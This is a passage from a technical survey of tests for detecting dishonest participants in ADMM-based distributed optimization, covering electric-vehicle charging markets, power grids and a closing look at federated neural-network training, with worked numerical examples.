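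Even honest aggregators try to influence one another's purchases in this scheme. The slope of $f_i$ with respect to a rival's purchases in hour $t$ is $x_{ii,t}\,P_t'$, which is positive whenever $i$ buys in that hour. An honest aggregator therefore proposes smaller purchases for its rivals in the hours when it wants to charge, and only the ADMM terms that tie its answer to the consensus value limit this effect. A cheat does the same thing more strongly, so the test has to distinguish unusually strong influence from the normal amount.

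### The attacks

In a proportional attack, the cheat solves its local problem honestly but multiplies its proposal for a rival by $1-\lambda$ before sending it. The rival still needs enough energy for its cars, so its schedule becomes flatter and overlaps less with the cheat's.

In a shift attack, the cheat moves the earlier half of a rival's schedule $\mu$ hours earlier. If the honest proposal has 10 units in each of the hours 2, 3, 4 and 5, a one-hour shift gives 10 units in hours 1, 2, 4 and 5 and nothing in hour 3. In one simulation, a cheat that did this to two rivals at once got more energy at 3 am and needed less in the more expensive hours of 5 and 6 am.

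A cheat can also freeze its own schedule, always asking for the one that would be cheapest if it were the only aggregator, in the hope that the others will arrange theirs around it. This is the constant answer from the three-participant example, but only the part about the cheat itself stays constant. Perez-Diaz and colleagues combined freezing with the proportional and shift attacks, and aimed each attack at one rival or all of them.

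In the last attack, the cheat tries to frame an honest rival by moving its proposal for the rival towards what the rival asked for itself in the previous round. This hardly changes anyone's bill. The cheat hopes that the test will flag the rival, which might then have to sit out the day's trading.

Perez-Diaz and colleagues simulated the attacks on market data for the first ten days of November 2016, with three or four aggregators of 150,000 cars each.

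| Attack | Effect on the cheat's costs | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | lower with three aggregators; higher for everyone with four | good with three, unstable with four |
| Shift, with or without freezing | much lower | fails in the vast majority of cases |
| Freeze plus proportional | consistently lower | close to 100% |
| Framing | very small changes | 100% |

The savings from shift attacks are largely hypothetical because the study measured costs after 50 rounds whether or not the run had converged. A coordinator that waited for small residuals would not accept most of these schedules. The attack probably fails to converge because it always leaves a gap in the middle of the rival's schedule, so the two can agree only if the rival buys nothing in those hours.

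Freeze plus proportional is more dangerous because it passes the stopping rule. Its savings are modest in percentage terms. *Coordination Mechanisms for Electric Vehicle Aggregators* (Perez-Diaz, 2019), the doctoral thesis behind the study, plots them on scales of a few per cent. But the thesis also shows average costs of roughly 50 to 65 cents per car per day, so a fleet of 150,000 cars spends about 30 million euros a year, and a 1% saving is worth around 300,000 euros.

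### The difference matrix

The test is based on the idea that aggregators that want to charge at the same times should influence one another's schedules about equally. It uses only the proposals from the first two rounds. Perez-Diaz and colleagues assume that cheating starts in the second round, when each aggregator has seen the others' first proposals.

For each pair of aggregators, the coordinator computes

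$$d_{ij} = \big\| x_{ij}^{\text{round 2}} - x_{jj}^{\text{round 1}} \big\|,$$

the distance between what $i$ now proposes for $j$ and what $j$ first proposed for itself. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared hourly differences. These numbers form the difference matrix, with one row for each aggregator that exerts influence and one column for each that receives it. A diagonal entry $d_{ii}$ measures how far an aggregator has moved from its own first proposal.

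A made-up example has three aggregators of equal size and three hours. In round 1, aggregator 1 proposes (4, 8, 8) for itself. In round 2, aggregator 3 solves its local problem and gets (3, 6, 6) for aggregator 1. If it sent this, the hourly differences from aggregator 1's proposal would be 1, 2 and 2, and the entry $d_{31}$ would be $\sqrt{1+4+4} = 3$. Instead, it makes a proportional attack with $\lambda = \tfrac13$ and sends (2, 4, 4). The differences are now 2, 4 and 4, and the entry is $\sqrt{4+16+16} = 6$. The full matrix in this example is as follows.

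| Influence of | on 1 | on 2 | on 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregator 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Aggregator 2 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Aggregator 3 | 6.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |

The next step is to correct for size. The coordinator adds up the energy that each aggregator proposed for itself in round 1 to get its size $s_i$, and divides by the total for all aggregators to get its share $p_i$. The normalised entry is

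$$\bar d_{ij} = d_{ij}\,\frac{\sqrt{p_i}}{s_i + s_j}.$$

Here every size is 20 and every share is $\tfrac13$, so the correction multiplies all the entries by $\sqrt{1/3}/40 \approx 0.0144$.

The coordinator then takes the median of the off-diagonal entries and finds the entry furthest from it. It does the same separately for the diagonal entries, because an aggregator normally changes its own schedule by a different amount than it changes its rivals' schedules. In the example, the off-diagonal median is 3.1 before scaling. The furthest entry is 6.0, which is 2.9 from the median, or about 0.042 after scaling. On the diagonal, the largest distance from the median is 0.1, or about 0.001 after scaling.

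If the larger of these two distances exceeds a threshold $\alpha$, the coordinator accuses the aggregator whose row contains the entry. With $\alpha = 0.02$, it accuses aggregator 3, but with $\alpha = 0.05$ it misses the cheating. A very low threshold causes false accusations. If aggregator 3 had been honest and $d_{31}$ had been 3.0, the largest distance would have been about 0.002, and with a threshold of 0.001 the coordinator would still have accused it.

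The test uses the difference matrix to compare aggregators with one another, and it can reveal a cheat even when the run is converging normally. It does not use ADMM's stopping residuals, and the matrix contains neither the consensus value nor the dual variables. The test has to be applied early because all the proposals for a given aggregator end up equal in a run that converges. Every entry of a matrix computed from later rounds, including the cheat's, therefore shrinks towards zero, and a threshold chosen for the second round would miss the cheat.

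### Why size needs a correction

Without normalisation, ordinary differences in size can hide an attack. Perez-Diaz and colleagues give an example with two aggregators of 50,000 cars and two of 150,000, in which one of the small aggregators carries out a shift attack on the other. In the raw matrix, the differences between large and small aggregators exceed the effect of the attack, but after normalisation the attack stands out clearly.

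The formula implies how influence should vary with size in this example. If an honest small aggregator alters the other small one's schedule by 3 units, the correction treats the following influences as equally strong:

| Influence of | on a small aggregator | on a large aggregator |
|---|---|---|
| Small aggregator | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Large aggregator | 3.5 | 5.2 |

If a small aggregator cheats by doubling its influence on the other small aggregator, that influence reaches 6 units. A small aggregator normally has that much influence on a large one, so the entry doesn't stand out in the raw matrix. After the correction, that entry is twice as large as the others.

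Perez-Diaz and colleagues chose this formula by experiment rather than deriving it from ADMM. It flattened the honest entries best in extensive simulations with various fleet sizes, attacks and attack strengths. They present the overall framework as applicable to ADMM in general, but there is no guarantee that this formula would also work best in another market, let alone for another kind of problem.

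### How often the test was right

The main evaluation used every day of November 2016 in the Spanish day-ahead market, and arrival and departure times from a survey of Spanish drivers. The simulations had three to seven aggregators, each with 150,000 cars. Accuracy, the share of aggregators that the test classified correctly, was at or very close to 1 for most attacks, given a suitable threshold. Stronger attacks were easier to detect, and adding aggregators usually made detection slightly harder. The shift attack was the only one for which accuracy stayed below 1 at every number of aggregators tested.

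These accuracy figures need a baseline because most aggregators are honest. With one cheat among $n$ aggregators, labelling all of them honest gives an accuracy of $(n-1)/n$, which is 0.67 for three aggregators and 0.86 for seven. If a test never flags an honest aggregator and detects the cheat in a fraction $c$ of the runs, its accuracy is $(n-1+c)/n$. An accuracy of 0.95 with seven aggregators would then mean that $c = 0.65$, so the test would miss the cheat in about one run in three.

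The baselines in the study seem to be higher than this formula gives. Perez-Diaz's charts for equal fleets include the baselines, and they cover only accuracies from somewhat below 0.9 upwards, even with three aggregators. Presumably some of the simulated runs had no cheat, so calling everyone honest was entirely correct in those runs. An accuracy close to 1 still beats the baseline, but by less than it would beat two thirds.

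Accuracy also counts a missed cheat and a false accusation as equally bad, and the study reports false accusations separately only for the framing attack. A company facing exclusion from the market would care a great deal about how often the test makes false accusations.

The test performed less well when the fleets differed in size. Perez-Diaz and colleagues tried two cases with three aggregators. In the first, the cheat had 450,000 cars and the others had 150,000 each. In the second, the victim had 450,000 and the cheat and a bystander had 150,000 each. The test still beat the baseline in the vast majority of settings and reached perfect accuracy for some strong attacks, including freeze plus proportional. Against weak attacks, it was sometimes no better than labelling every aggregator honest. Perez-Diaz and colleagues conclude that their normalisation does not remove enough of the natural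 variation.

A ratio of three to one is not extreme for competing companies, and size is only one way they can differ. Elsewhere in the thesis, Perez-Diaz simulates three fleets of equal size whose cars arrive at 2, 4 and 6 pm respectively and all leave at midnight. The later the cars arrive, the less freedom their aggregator has and the more it pays. In the detection experiments, however, every fleet follows the same arrival and departure pattern. Aggregators of equal size were therefore nearly identical, which is the easiest case for a test meant to find the odd one out.

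### Framing an honest rival

Attempts to frame another aggregator mostly failed because of the threshold rule. Suppose that aggregator 3 in the example wants to frame aggregator 1 and sends back what aggregator 1 had asked for, (4, 8, 8). The entry $d_{31}$ is then 0, which makes aggregator 1 seem to influence aggregator 3 much more than aggregator 3 influences it. But the coordinator compares every entry with the median, not with the entry for the opposite direction. The entry furthest from the median is now the 0 in aggregator 3's own row, so the test flags aggregator 3.

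The exception was the case where the victim had 450,000 cars and the framer was smaller. When the threshold was low, a weak framing attack led the test to accuse the victim in up to 80% of runs. However, the test accused the same aggregator even more often when nobody cheated, because it was the largest and stood out anyway. The attack made false accusations rarer because it sometimes made the framer stand out. Raising the threshold eliminated false accusations.

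Perez-Diaz and colleagues expect framing to work better if the test can flag several aggregators at once. The test could then flag a large victim because of its size, as well as the framer because of its attack.

### What the test takes for granted

The test assumes that at most one aggregator cheats. Perez-Diaz and colleagues justify this with a game-theoretic argument that if detection were perfect, nobody would gain by being the only one to cheat, so universal honesty would be an equilibrium. But their detection is imperfect, and the argument does not rule out several aggregators agreeing to cheat together. If two of the three aggregators in the example doubled their influence on everyone, four of the six off-diagonal entries would be high. The median would then be high too, and the test would flag the honest aggregator. Perez-Diaz and colleagues suggest flagging every aggregator with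 an entry beyond the threshold, but this would not help here because the median would still be too high.

With only two aggregators, the test cannot identify a single cheat either. The median of two off-diagonal entries lies halfway between them, so both are equally far from it.

The test also assumes that every aggregator, including the cheat, reports its own schedule truthfully. Perez-Diaz and colleagues argue that an aggregator has no reason to misreport because it wants the best schedule for its own cars. This fits poorly with their freeze attack, in which the cheat asks for a schedule that ignores everyone else. The first-round proposals matter most, since the test uses them as the reference point for influence and the measure of size. The coordinator could instead estimate size from an aggregator's actual number of cars or its purchases on earlier days.

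The assumption also excludes the consistent lie described in the previous section. For example, an aggregator could pretend its cars leave two hours earlier than they do and then follow the algorithm exactly. Perez-Diaz and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. Their test checks whether an aggregator computes faithfully, and they suggest combining it with penalties and with payments that reward truthful statements of need.

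Strong influence also does not prove that the computation was unfaithful. The slope $x_{ii,t}\,P_t'$ depends on how steeply an aggregator expects prices to rise with demand. In practice, price functions are forecasts, and an honest aggregator that forecasts a steeper rise would influence its rivals more strongly.

The simulated cheats also use the same attack at the same strength in every round from the second onward. A real cheat could behave honestly for two rounds and begin in the third, or adjust its attack while watching the run converge. Perez-Diaz and colleagues call their attacks "somewhat myopic" and expect cleverer ones to save more and be harder to detect. They propose following each aggregator over many rounds and building a confidence score, but they did not test this.

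### Later work

No later study appears to have extended the difference matrix, although Perez-Diaz released the simulation data under an open licence as *Dataset for "Coordination Mechanisms for Electric Vehicle Aggregators"*. Research on detecting manipulation in ADMM moved towards comparing one participant's successive answers with each other, as in *On the Detection of Shared Data Manipulation in Distributed Optimization* (2023). Zhong and Angeli doubt that detection can work against participants who replace their cost functions with false ones, and design payments instead.

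Islam (2026), in *Fair and Efficient Distributed EV Charging Coordination*, applies a stricter standard to electric vehicle charging, requiring a practical defence to catch every violation with certainty and raise no false alarms. The paper's table of earlier defences lists the detection of deviating aggregators, probably a reference to the influence test, as statistical and empirical. Islam also considers the possibility, which the influence test leaves out, that the operator coordinating the charging may cheat too, by sending different signals to different cars.

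## Tests that check whether a participant's answers fit together

The influence test flags participants who differ from the rest, so it works poorly when honest participants differ from one another. A coordinator can instead compare each participant's messages with the same participant's earlier ones. This can work even if the participants have nothing in common, as long as each is supposed to solve the same private problem in every round. The more developed tests of this kind calculate the slopes implied by the answers. Cruder ones only track the residuals, which the coordinator already computes to decide when to stop.

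### Watching the residuals

*Detection of False Data Injection Attacks in Distributed State Estimation* (Obata, Kobayashi and Yamashita, 2023) deals with state estimation, in which operators work out the voltages and flows in a power grid from noisy measurements. It detects false measurements using the residual, which is the difference between a measured value and its estimate, calculated from ADMM's provisional estimates. This residual is different from ADMM's primal and dual residuals, as is often the case in power-grid research.

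A false measurement can be detectable because physical laws link it to the true ones. Power that flows into a junction has to flow out again, so one altered reading conflicts with the readings around it. No such law links one company's private costs to another's. In a consensus problem, the primal and dual residuals measure only how far the participants disagree and how fast the consensus value is changing.

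The gaps between participants' answers and the consensus value can still reveal a change of behaviour. Suppose the third participant in the running example is honest for three rounds and then sends 4 for the rest of the run. The largest gap falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, then jumps to about 1.46. No honest participant in the example would cause such a jump. But the false objective with $m = 10$ causes no jump, because its gaps halve in every round, as in the honest run.

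Alkhraijah and colleagues describe their earlier detector, which was designed to find subtler patterns. It is a neural network with eight hidden layers that takes as input the size of the primal residual in each of the last 50 rounds. They trained it on examples of honest and manipulated runs. It might detect unusually slow convergence or oscillation, but the residuals give it little evidence of manipulation when a run converges normally to the wrong point.

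### What an answer reveals about the objective

The coordinator can learn more by asking which objective would have produced the answers. As the constant answer illustrated, it can use ADMM's messages to compute the slope that an honest participant's objective must have at each answer. This slope is the implied gradient,

$$g_i^{k+1} = -\,y_i^k - \rho\,(x_i^{k+1} - z^k).$$

Each round gives the coordinator the slope of the claimed objective at one more point.

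If the honest answer is $x$ but the participant sends $x + \delta$, the formula gives an implied gradient of $\nabla f_i(x) - \rho\delta$. When $\delta$ is positive, the slope therefore appears lower at a point further to the right, whereas the slope of a convex function never falls from left to right.

The participant that switches to 4 in round 4 shows the effect. Its honest answers were all 2, with an implied slope of −2. When it sends 4, the dual variable and the last consensus value are both 1.75, so the implied slope is $-1.75 - (4 - 1.75) = -4$. The implied slope falls from −2 at an answer of 2 to −4 at an answer of 4, which is impossible for a convex objective.

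This calculation also undermines privacy, which is one of the reasons for using ADMM. A coordinator that tests the messages can reconstruct much of a participant's private information, although Munsing and Moura write that the messages do not directly reveal it. If the coordinator knows that an objective is a quadratic in one variable, the slopes at two different answers determine it up to a constant, so an honest participant can reveal its costs within two rounds.

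### Testing for negative curvature

Munsing and Moura's test estimates the curvature of the claimed objective. With one unknown, curvature is the change in slope divided by the change in the answer. With $n$ unknowns it is an $n \times n$ matrix $H$, called the Hessian, which describes how each component of the slope changes along each coordinate. For two points that are not too far apart,

$$g^j - g^i \approx H\,(x^j - x^i).$$

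One pair of points gives $n$ equations, but $H$ has $n^2$ entries, so the coordinator needs $n+1$ points. These provide $n$ differences, which give the required $n^2$ equations if they are linearly independent. The coordinator solves for $H$ and computes its eigenvalues, which are all zero or positive if the slope never falls along any straight line. If any eigenvalue is negative, the participant cannot have minimised a convex function, and the coordinator flags the participant.

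Suppose a participant sends the answers (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1), and its implied gradients are (2, 3), (0, 0) and (3, 2). The differences give

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has the eigenvalues 5 and −1. The slope rises along each coordinate but falls along the diagonal on which one coordinate increases and the other decreases, so the test flags the participant.

The attacker in the experiments tries to prevent convergence by moving every component of its answer up or down by 10% at random in each round. In the running example, the third participant might send 2.2 instead of 2 in round 1, and 1.77 instead of 1.97 in round 2. The implied slopes are −2.2 at 2.2 and about −1.84 at 1.77, so the estimated curvature is about −0.85.

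Munsing and Moura randomly generated quadratic problems for two parties with at most two shared variables. Without an attack, 10,000 problems took a median of 63 rounds to converge and never more than 216. Under attack, about 86% had not converged after 500 rounds. They then ran the test on 500 attacked and 500 honest problems. It detected 479 of the attacks and raised no false alarms, though zero false alarms in 500 honest runs is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%.

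The results depended heavily on which rounds went into the estimate. Using the latest rounds, the test wrongly flagged 17% of the honest runs, because honest answers hardly move late in a run and the calculation then divides tiny rounding errors by tiny distances. Munsing and Moura got the better results by comparing the current round with round 2 and with a round halfway through the run. Some of the 21 missed attacks may have been harmless, because some problems converge quickly despite the noise, before the coordinator has enough points to detect it.

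The test is harder to use on larger problems. With 100 shared variables, it could not start until round 102, by which time most of the honest runs in the experiment had finished. Munsing and Moura note that using the symmetry of a smooth function's Hessian would roughly halve the number of points needed, but they didn't try it.

A more basic limitation is that the high detection rate was measured on random noise, which is what a saboteur would use. The simplest lie for a strategic participant is to answer as if it had a different convex objective, for which every estimated eigenvalue is zero or positive. The detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how many strategic participants the test would catch.

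### Comparing successive answers

A coordinator can check convexity without estimating the whole matrix. *Anomaly Detection of Transactive Energy Systems with Competitive Markets* (2020) tests whether the gradient changes in the direction that convexity requires, using only data that the participants already exchange. Alkhraijah and colleagues derive a particularly simple condition, which they call solutions consistency, in a paper they later retitled *On the Detection of Shared Data Manipulation in Distributed Optimization*.

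A convex function lies on or above each of its tangents. For two successive answers $x^k$ and $x^{k+1}$ from the same participant, with implied gradients $g^k$ and $g^{k+1}$, this means that

$$f(x^{k+1}) \ge f(x^k) + g^k\cdot(x^{k+1}-x^k),$$
$$f(x^k) \ge f(x^{k+1}) + g^{k+1}\cdot(x^k - x^{k+1}).$$

Adding the two lines cancels the private values of $f$ and leaves

$$(g^{k+1} - g^k)\cdot(x^{k+1} - x^k) \ge 0.$$

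The change in the implied gradient follows from its definition. Since $y^k - y^{k-1} = \rho(x^k - z^k)$,

$$g^{k+1} - g^k = -\rho(x^k - z^k) - \rho(x^{k+1} - x^k - z^k + z^{k-1}) = -\rho\,(x^{k+1} - 2z^k + z^{k-1}).$$

Substituting this and dividing by $-\rho$ gives solutions consistency:

$$(x^{k+1} - 2z^k + z^{k-1})\cdot(x^{k+1} - x^k) \le 0.$$

The coordinator flags the participant if the left-hand side exceeds a small tolerance $\epsilon$, which allows for numerical error. Multiplied by $-\rho$ and divided by the squared length of the step, the left-hand side is the average curvature of the claimed objective between the two answers. The test thus measures curvature along a single direction, the one in which the participant's answer happened to move. (Alkhraijah and colleagues also recommend it for non-convex objectives, but the derivation needs convexity.)

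The condition can be stated geometrically using the point $2z^k - z^{k-1}$, which is where the consensus value would go next if it repeated its last move. When the answer is a single number, the participant passes if its new answer lies between its previous answer and this point. In several dimensions, the new answer must lie in the ball whose diameter is the line segment between those two points.

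Applied to the third participant in the running example, the test gives the following values.

| Behaviour | Answers compared | Left-hand side | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, $m = 4$ | 2 and 2 (rounds 1, 2) | $0 \times 0 = 0$ | no |
| False objective, $m = 10$ | 5 and 4.5 (rounds 1, 2) | $0.5 \times (-0.5) = -0.25$ | no |
| Sends 4 from round 1 | 4 and 4 (rounds 1, 2) | $0.67 \times 0 = 0$ | no |
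| Honest, then sends 4 from round 4 | 2 and 4 (rounds 3, 4) | $2 \times 2 = 4$ | yes |

The false objective passes because it is convex and the participant sticks to it. The constant 4 passes because the step between answers is always zero, so the product is zero however the slope changes. Passing a constant answer is somewhat reasonable, since the honest participant also happens to send 2 in every round. But the honest participant's implied slope stays at −2, while the slope implied by the constant 4 drifts. A coordinator could flag that drift if it knew the objective was smooth.

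The test catches the switch in round 4, but the participant passes in round 5 by sending 4 again.

A participant can even change its behaviour during the run without failing the test. Suppose the participant with $m = 0$ answers honestly in the first two rounds, sending 0 and then 1, and then keeps sending 1. Every product from then on is zero, and the consensus value converges to 1 instead of 2. The value of the participant's true objective falls from 2 to 0.5. An honest participant with the same objective and a physical limit of 1 would have sent exactly these answers.

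### How much more the coordinator could demand

Solutions consistency checks only one direction at a time, so it can miss a contradiction that Munsing and Moura's matrix reveals. The participant that sent (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1) moved along one coordinate and then along the other. It passes because the estimated curvature is 2 in both steps. The negative curvature lies along the diagonal between its first and last answers.

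The coordinator could catch this by applying the tangent argument to every pair of rounds, not just successive ones. Between the first and last answers, the slope changes by (1, −1) and the position changes by (−1, 1). The dot product of these changes is −2, but convexity requires it to be zero or more. This check needs no matrix inversion, and 100 rounds contain only 4,950 pairs.

There is also a complete test for convexity. The coordinator asks whether it can assign a value $v_i$ to the objective at each answer $x_i$ of one participant, numbered by round, such that

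$$v_j \ge v_i + g_i\cdot(x_j - x_i)\quad\text{for all rounds } i \text{ and } j.$$

If no such values $v_i$ exist, no convex objective fits the answers. If they do, the function $\max_i\,[\,v_i + g_i\cdot(x - x_i)\,]$ is convex and has the right slope at every answer. A participant that honestly minimised this function would have sent the same messages. So if the coordinator accepts any convex objective, no other test of one participant's messages can detect more than this one.

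### Measuring the distance to the final point

Alkhraijah and colleagues' other condition, convergence consistency, looks at the whole run after it has finished. The proof that ADMM converges uses a quantity that combines the distance of the dual variables and of the consensus value from their optimal values. For consensus ADMM it is

$$V^k = \sum_i \Big( \tfrac{1}{\rho}\,\|y_i^k - y_i^*\|^2 + \rho\,\|z^k - z^*\|^2 \Big).$$

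If every participant minimises a fixed convex objective, $V^k$ cannot increase from one round to the next. The coordinator does not know the optimal values $y_i^*$ and $z^*$, so it uses their values at the end of the run instead. It suspects manipulation if $V^k$ rises by more than a tolerance.

The reference point for a manipulated run therefore comes from the run itself. In the running example, the distances from each run's exact limit are as follows.

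| Behaviour of the third participant | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| False objective, $m = 10$ | 26 | 6.5 | 1.63 | 0.41 |
| Honest, then sends 4 from round 4 | 65 | 49.3 | 42.3 | 18.1 |

The distance for the false objective falls by three quarters per round, exactly as in the honest run. The distance from the honest optimum would have risen from 2 in round 1 to 12.5 in round 2, but a coordinator could measure that only if it already knew the honest optimum, and then it would not need a test.

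The convergence consistency test also misses the switch in round 4, which the solutions consistency test catches. The honest rounds moved the consensus value from 0 towards 2, which brought it closer to its eventual limit of 4. After the switch, the participant behaves as if its only possible answer were 4. This corresponds to a convex problem, so ADMM's convergence proof guarantees that the distance keeps falling. Only the honest rounds before such a switch can trigger an alarm, and only if they moved away from the point where the run eventually ended.

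Alkhraijah and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The coordinator can apply the test only after the run has converged, and it needs every participant's messages. An alarm does not show which participant cheated, and the condition applies only to convex problems. Solutions consistency, by comparison, works during the run and for each participant separately.

### Trials on power networks

Alkhraijah and colleagues tried out the tests on three standard power grid models, with 3, 14 and 118 nodes. They divided each grid into three areas and let one area cheat to raise the output of its own generators. In each of 100 runs, they varied demand at random between 50% and 150% of its usual level and started the attack at a random point in the first 100 rounds.

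The attacker used one of three strategies. In the simple attack, it repeats a target value chosen in advance. In the feedback attack, it adjusts its messages according to how far the others still are from the target, so that the messages look less rigid. In the bilevel attack, it predicts how its neighbours will respond and chooses messages that bring everyone, within two rounds, to agree on a point it likes.

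All three strategies raised the total generation cost, by about 70% on the smallest grid, 24% to 29% on the 14-node grid and 20% to 29% on the largest. The neural network here is a newer one with four hidden layers, and its inputs are the values of the solutions consistency formula from the last ten rounds instead of the residuals. The detection rates were as follows.

| Grid | Test | Simple | Feedback | Bilevel |
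|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nodes | Convergence consistency | 73.7% | 97.2% | 100% |
| | Solutions consistency | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| | Neural network | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 14 nodes | Convergence consistency | 0% | 1.9% | 100% |
| | Solutions consistency | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |
| | Neural network | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 118 nodes | Convergence consistency | 80.9% | 91.1% | 94.2% |
| | Solutions consistency | 98.5% | 100% | 94.2% |
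| | Neural network | 99.2% | 99.9% | 94.2% |

Neither formula raised any false alarms, partly because Alkhraijah and colleagues chose the tolerances to avoid them. For convergence consistency, they needed a tolerance of 5 on the largest grid and 0.1 on the others. A coordinator would have to set these values before it knew how honest runs on its own grid behaved. The neural network has no comparable setting, and it flagged 2.2% of honest runs on the largest grid. An operator that solved the problem every five minutes would get about six false alarms a day.

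Solutions consistency does very well against the simple attack, presumably because it detects the jump from the last honest answer to the target, as in the running example. Alkhraijah and colleagues say it works because the attacker keeps sending the same values, but that may not be the reason, since repetition makes the formula zero. An attacker that started in the first round would not have to jump. If the starting round was equally likely to be any of the first hundred, about 1% of attacks started in the first round, which might account for most of the 1.5% that the test missed.

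The running example may also explain why convergence consistency failed completely against the simple attack on the 14-node grid. If the honest rounds usually brought the run closer to the attacker's target, the distance would never have risen. On the largest grid, each of the three tests detected exactly 94.2% of the bilevel attacks. They probably missed the same runs, perhaps because the attacker found little to gain in them and hardly changed its messages.

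The stopping rule may also explain some of the bilevel attack's success. Alkhraijah and colleagues ended a run as soon as the primal residual was small, without checking the dual residual. An attacker that forces a sudden agreement makes the primal residual small, but the consensus value may have moved a long way in that round, which would make the dual residual large. Requiring both residuals to be small would presumably have prolonged many of these runs, and the attacker would have had to keep deceiving its neighbours.

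These trials measure how well the tests detect a participant that changes its behaviour during a run. No attacker claimed a false convex objective from the first round and kept to it. The simulations also used a simplified, convex model of the grid, so they are not evidence of how the tests perform on non-convex problems.

### Attackers that know the tests

Alkhraijah and colleagues repeated the trials with attackers that knew the tests and adapted their messages to pass them. The two formulas then offered little protection. Attackers using the feedback strategy always satisfied them, on all three grids. This is unsurprising, because every round leaves a ball of acceptable answers, and the attacker can pick the one closest to what it wants.

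The neural network was harder to evade. No adapted attack evaded it on the two larger grids. On the smallest, only the bilevel attack did, and it succeeded in most cases. The network checks ten rounds together, so an attacker that chooses its messages one round at a time can reach a point where no message it could send would pass.

They then trained the network on the attacks that had escaped it, let the attacker adapt again, and repeated this 16 times on the smallest grid. After that, fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeded. Including the solutions consistency formula in the defence made the training faster because it left the attacker fewer options.

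These failures are partly due to the attacker's limited computing time. Finding an undetectable bilevel attack is a hard optimisation problem, and Alkhraijah and colleagues stopped each search after 100 seconds. They point out that the training does not rule out a successful attack. An attacker with a faster method, or one that could prepare overnight, might find one. A participant with a false convex objective could satisfy the two formulas without searching.

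### Checking a neighbour without a coordinator

In a decentralised network, participants would have to run the tests on one another. Alkhraijah and colleagues say that one advantage of solutions consistency is that neighbours can compute it. But the formula adds up contributions from everything a participant shares with anyone, and a neighbour may see only part of that.

Suppose a participant shares the variable $a$ with one neighbour and $b$ with another, and its objective is $\tfrac12(a-b)^2$. In one round, its answer for $a$ rises by 1 and its answer for $b$ rises by 2. The slope with respect to $a$ is $a - b$, so it falls by 1 although $a$ has risen. The neighbour that sees only $a$ would conclude that the objective isn't convex and accuse an honest participant. A test that sees both variables can multiply the change in each slope by the change in its variable and add the results. This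 gives $(-1)\times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 1$, which is positive, as it should be for this convex objective.

Munsing and Moura describe a related problem with noise. A participant can tell that its neighbour's messages are noisy, but not whether the neighbour added the noise or is responding honestly to noise from someone further away. Munsing and Moura propose giving everyone access to the full message history, for example through a trusted central database or a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single participant can alter). Every participant could then run the same tests as a coordinator. But each participant could also compute everyone else's implied gradients, so companies that chose a decentralised method to protect their cost data would reveal it to all their competitors.

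## Which assumptions of the tests survive in neural network training

No published study appears to have run the influence test or the consistency tests on neural network training. Most of these tests need ADMM's dual variables and penalty parameter, which federated averaging does not have, so they could apply directly only to networks trained with ADMM.

### Networks trained with ADMM

Several research groups use ADMM-style methods in federated training. *FedPD* (2020) and *FedADMM* (Gong, Li and Freris, 2022) both use dual variables to cope with unequal data. FedADMM sends no more data per round than federated averaging and lets participants do different amounts of local work. It needed up to 87% fewer rounds than competing methods to reach a given accuracy.

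*Preconditioned Inexact Stochastic ADMM for Deep Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes PISA, a method in which each participant computes one gradient per round on a small random sample of its data. In a test with ten participants who each held images of only one handwritten digit, a version of PISA reached 95% accuracy, against 53% for federated averaging and 54% for the best of three other methods. The paper also reports training GPT-2 language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but on four processors rather than with separate owners of data.

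*Co-VLA* (Li, Er and colleagues, 2026) stays closest to textbook consensus ADMM. It trains models that turn camera images and plain-language instructions into robot movements, with ten simulated participants who each hold data for one task. On the longest tasks, its 0.45-billion-parameter model succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 63% under federated averaging and 70% when one computer had all the data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) present the newest method in *A Multi-Step Inertial ADMM Algorithm for Federated Learning*. Their server extrapolates from several past rounds to speed up convergence, and they prove convergence for the variant that looks back one step.

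Without convexity, these methods have weaker guarantees than ordinary ADMM. They typically lead to a stationary point, where the slope of the total loss is zero, but this point may not even be a local minimum. *Windowed and Quantized Group-Based ADMM for Distributed Optimization in Heterogeneous Edge Networks* (2026) credits Hong and colleagues with a convergence analysis for non-convex consensus problems, under suitable assumptions and penalty parameters.

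PISA's proof assumes only that the gradient changes at a limited rate within a bounded region. The penalty parameter must start at no less than eight times that rate and then grows by a constant factor every round. At the largest factor allowed, 4/3, it is 315 times as large after 20 rounds. This growth forces the participants together wherever they are, so the proof that they end at a stationary point also requires the growth to be slow enough for the length of the run. Zhou and colleagues note that the condition on the starting value is sufficient but not necessary, and need not be strictly enforced in practice.

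### Convexity

The loss of even a tiny network is not convex. Suppose a network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and is trained to output 1 when the input is 1. Its loss is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. At $a = b = 0$, the loss curves upwards if $a$ and $b$ change in opposite directions and downwards if they change in the same direction.

An honest participant with such a loss can fail the solutions consistency test. The simplest case has one variable and the objective $f(x) = -\tfrac{c}{2}x^2$, with $c$ between 0 and $\rho$. The quadratic term in ADMM's local problem outweighs the downward curve, so the problem has exactly one solution, $x = (\rho z - y)/(\rho - c)$. The slope at the answer is $-cx$, which falls as $x$ rises. Putting this into the published formula gives

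$$(x^{k+1} - 2z^k + z^{k-1})(x^{k+1}-x^k) = \frac{c}{\rho}\,(x^{k+1}-x^k)^2,$$

which is positive whenever the answer moves, whereas the test requires it to be zero or less.

For instance, the third participant in the running example could have the objective $-\tfrac14x^2$ instead of $\tfrac12(x-4)^2$. The total objective is still convex, and ADMM converges to 4/3 as smoothly as before. The third participant answers 0 in round 1 and 4/3 in round 2, and the first consensus value is 1/3. The formula gives $(\tfrac43 - \tfrac23 + 0)\times\tfrac43 = \tfrac89$, so the coordinator flags a participant that did everything correctly.

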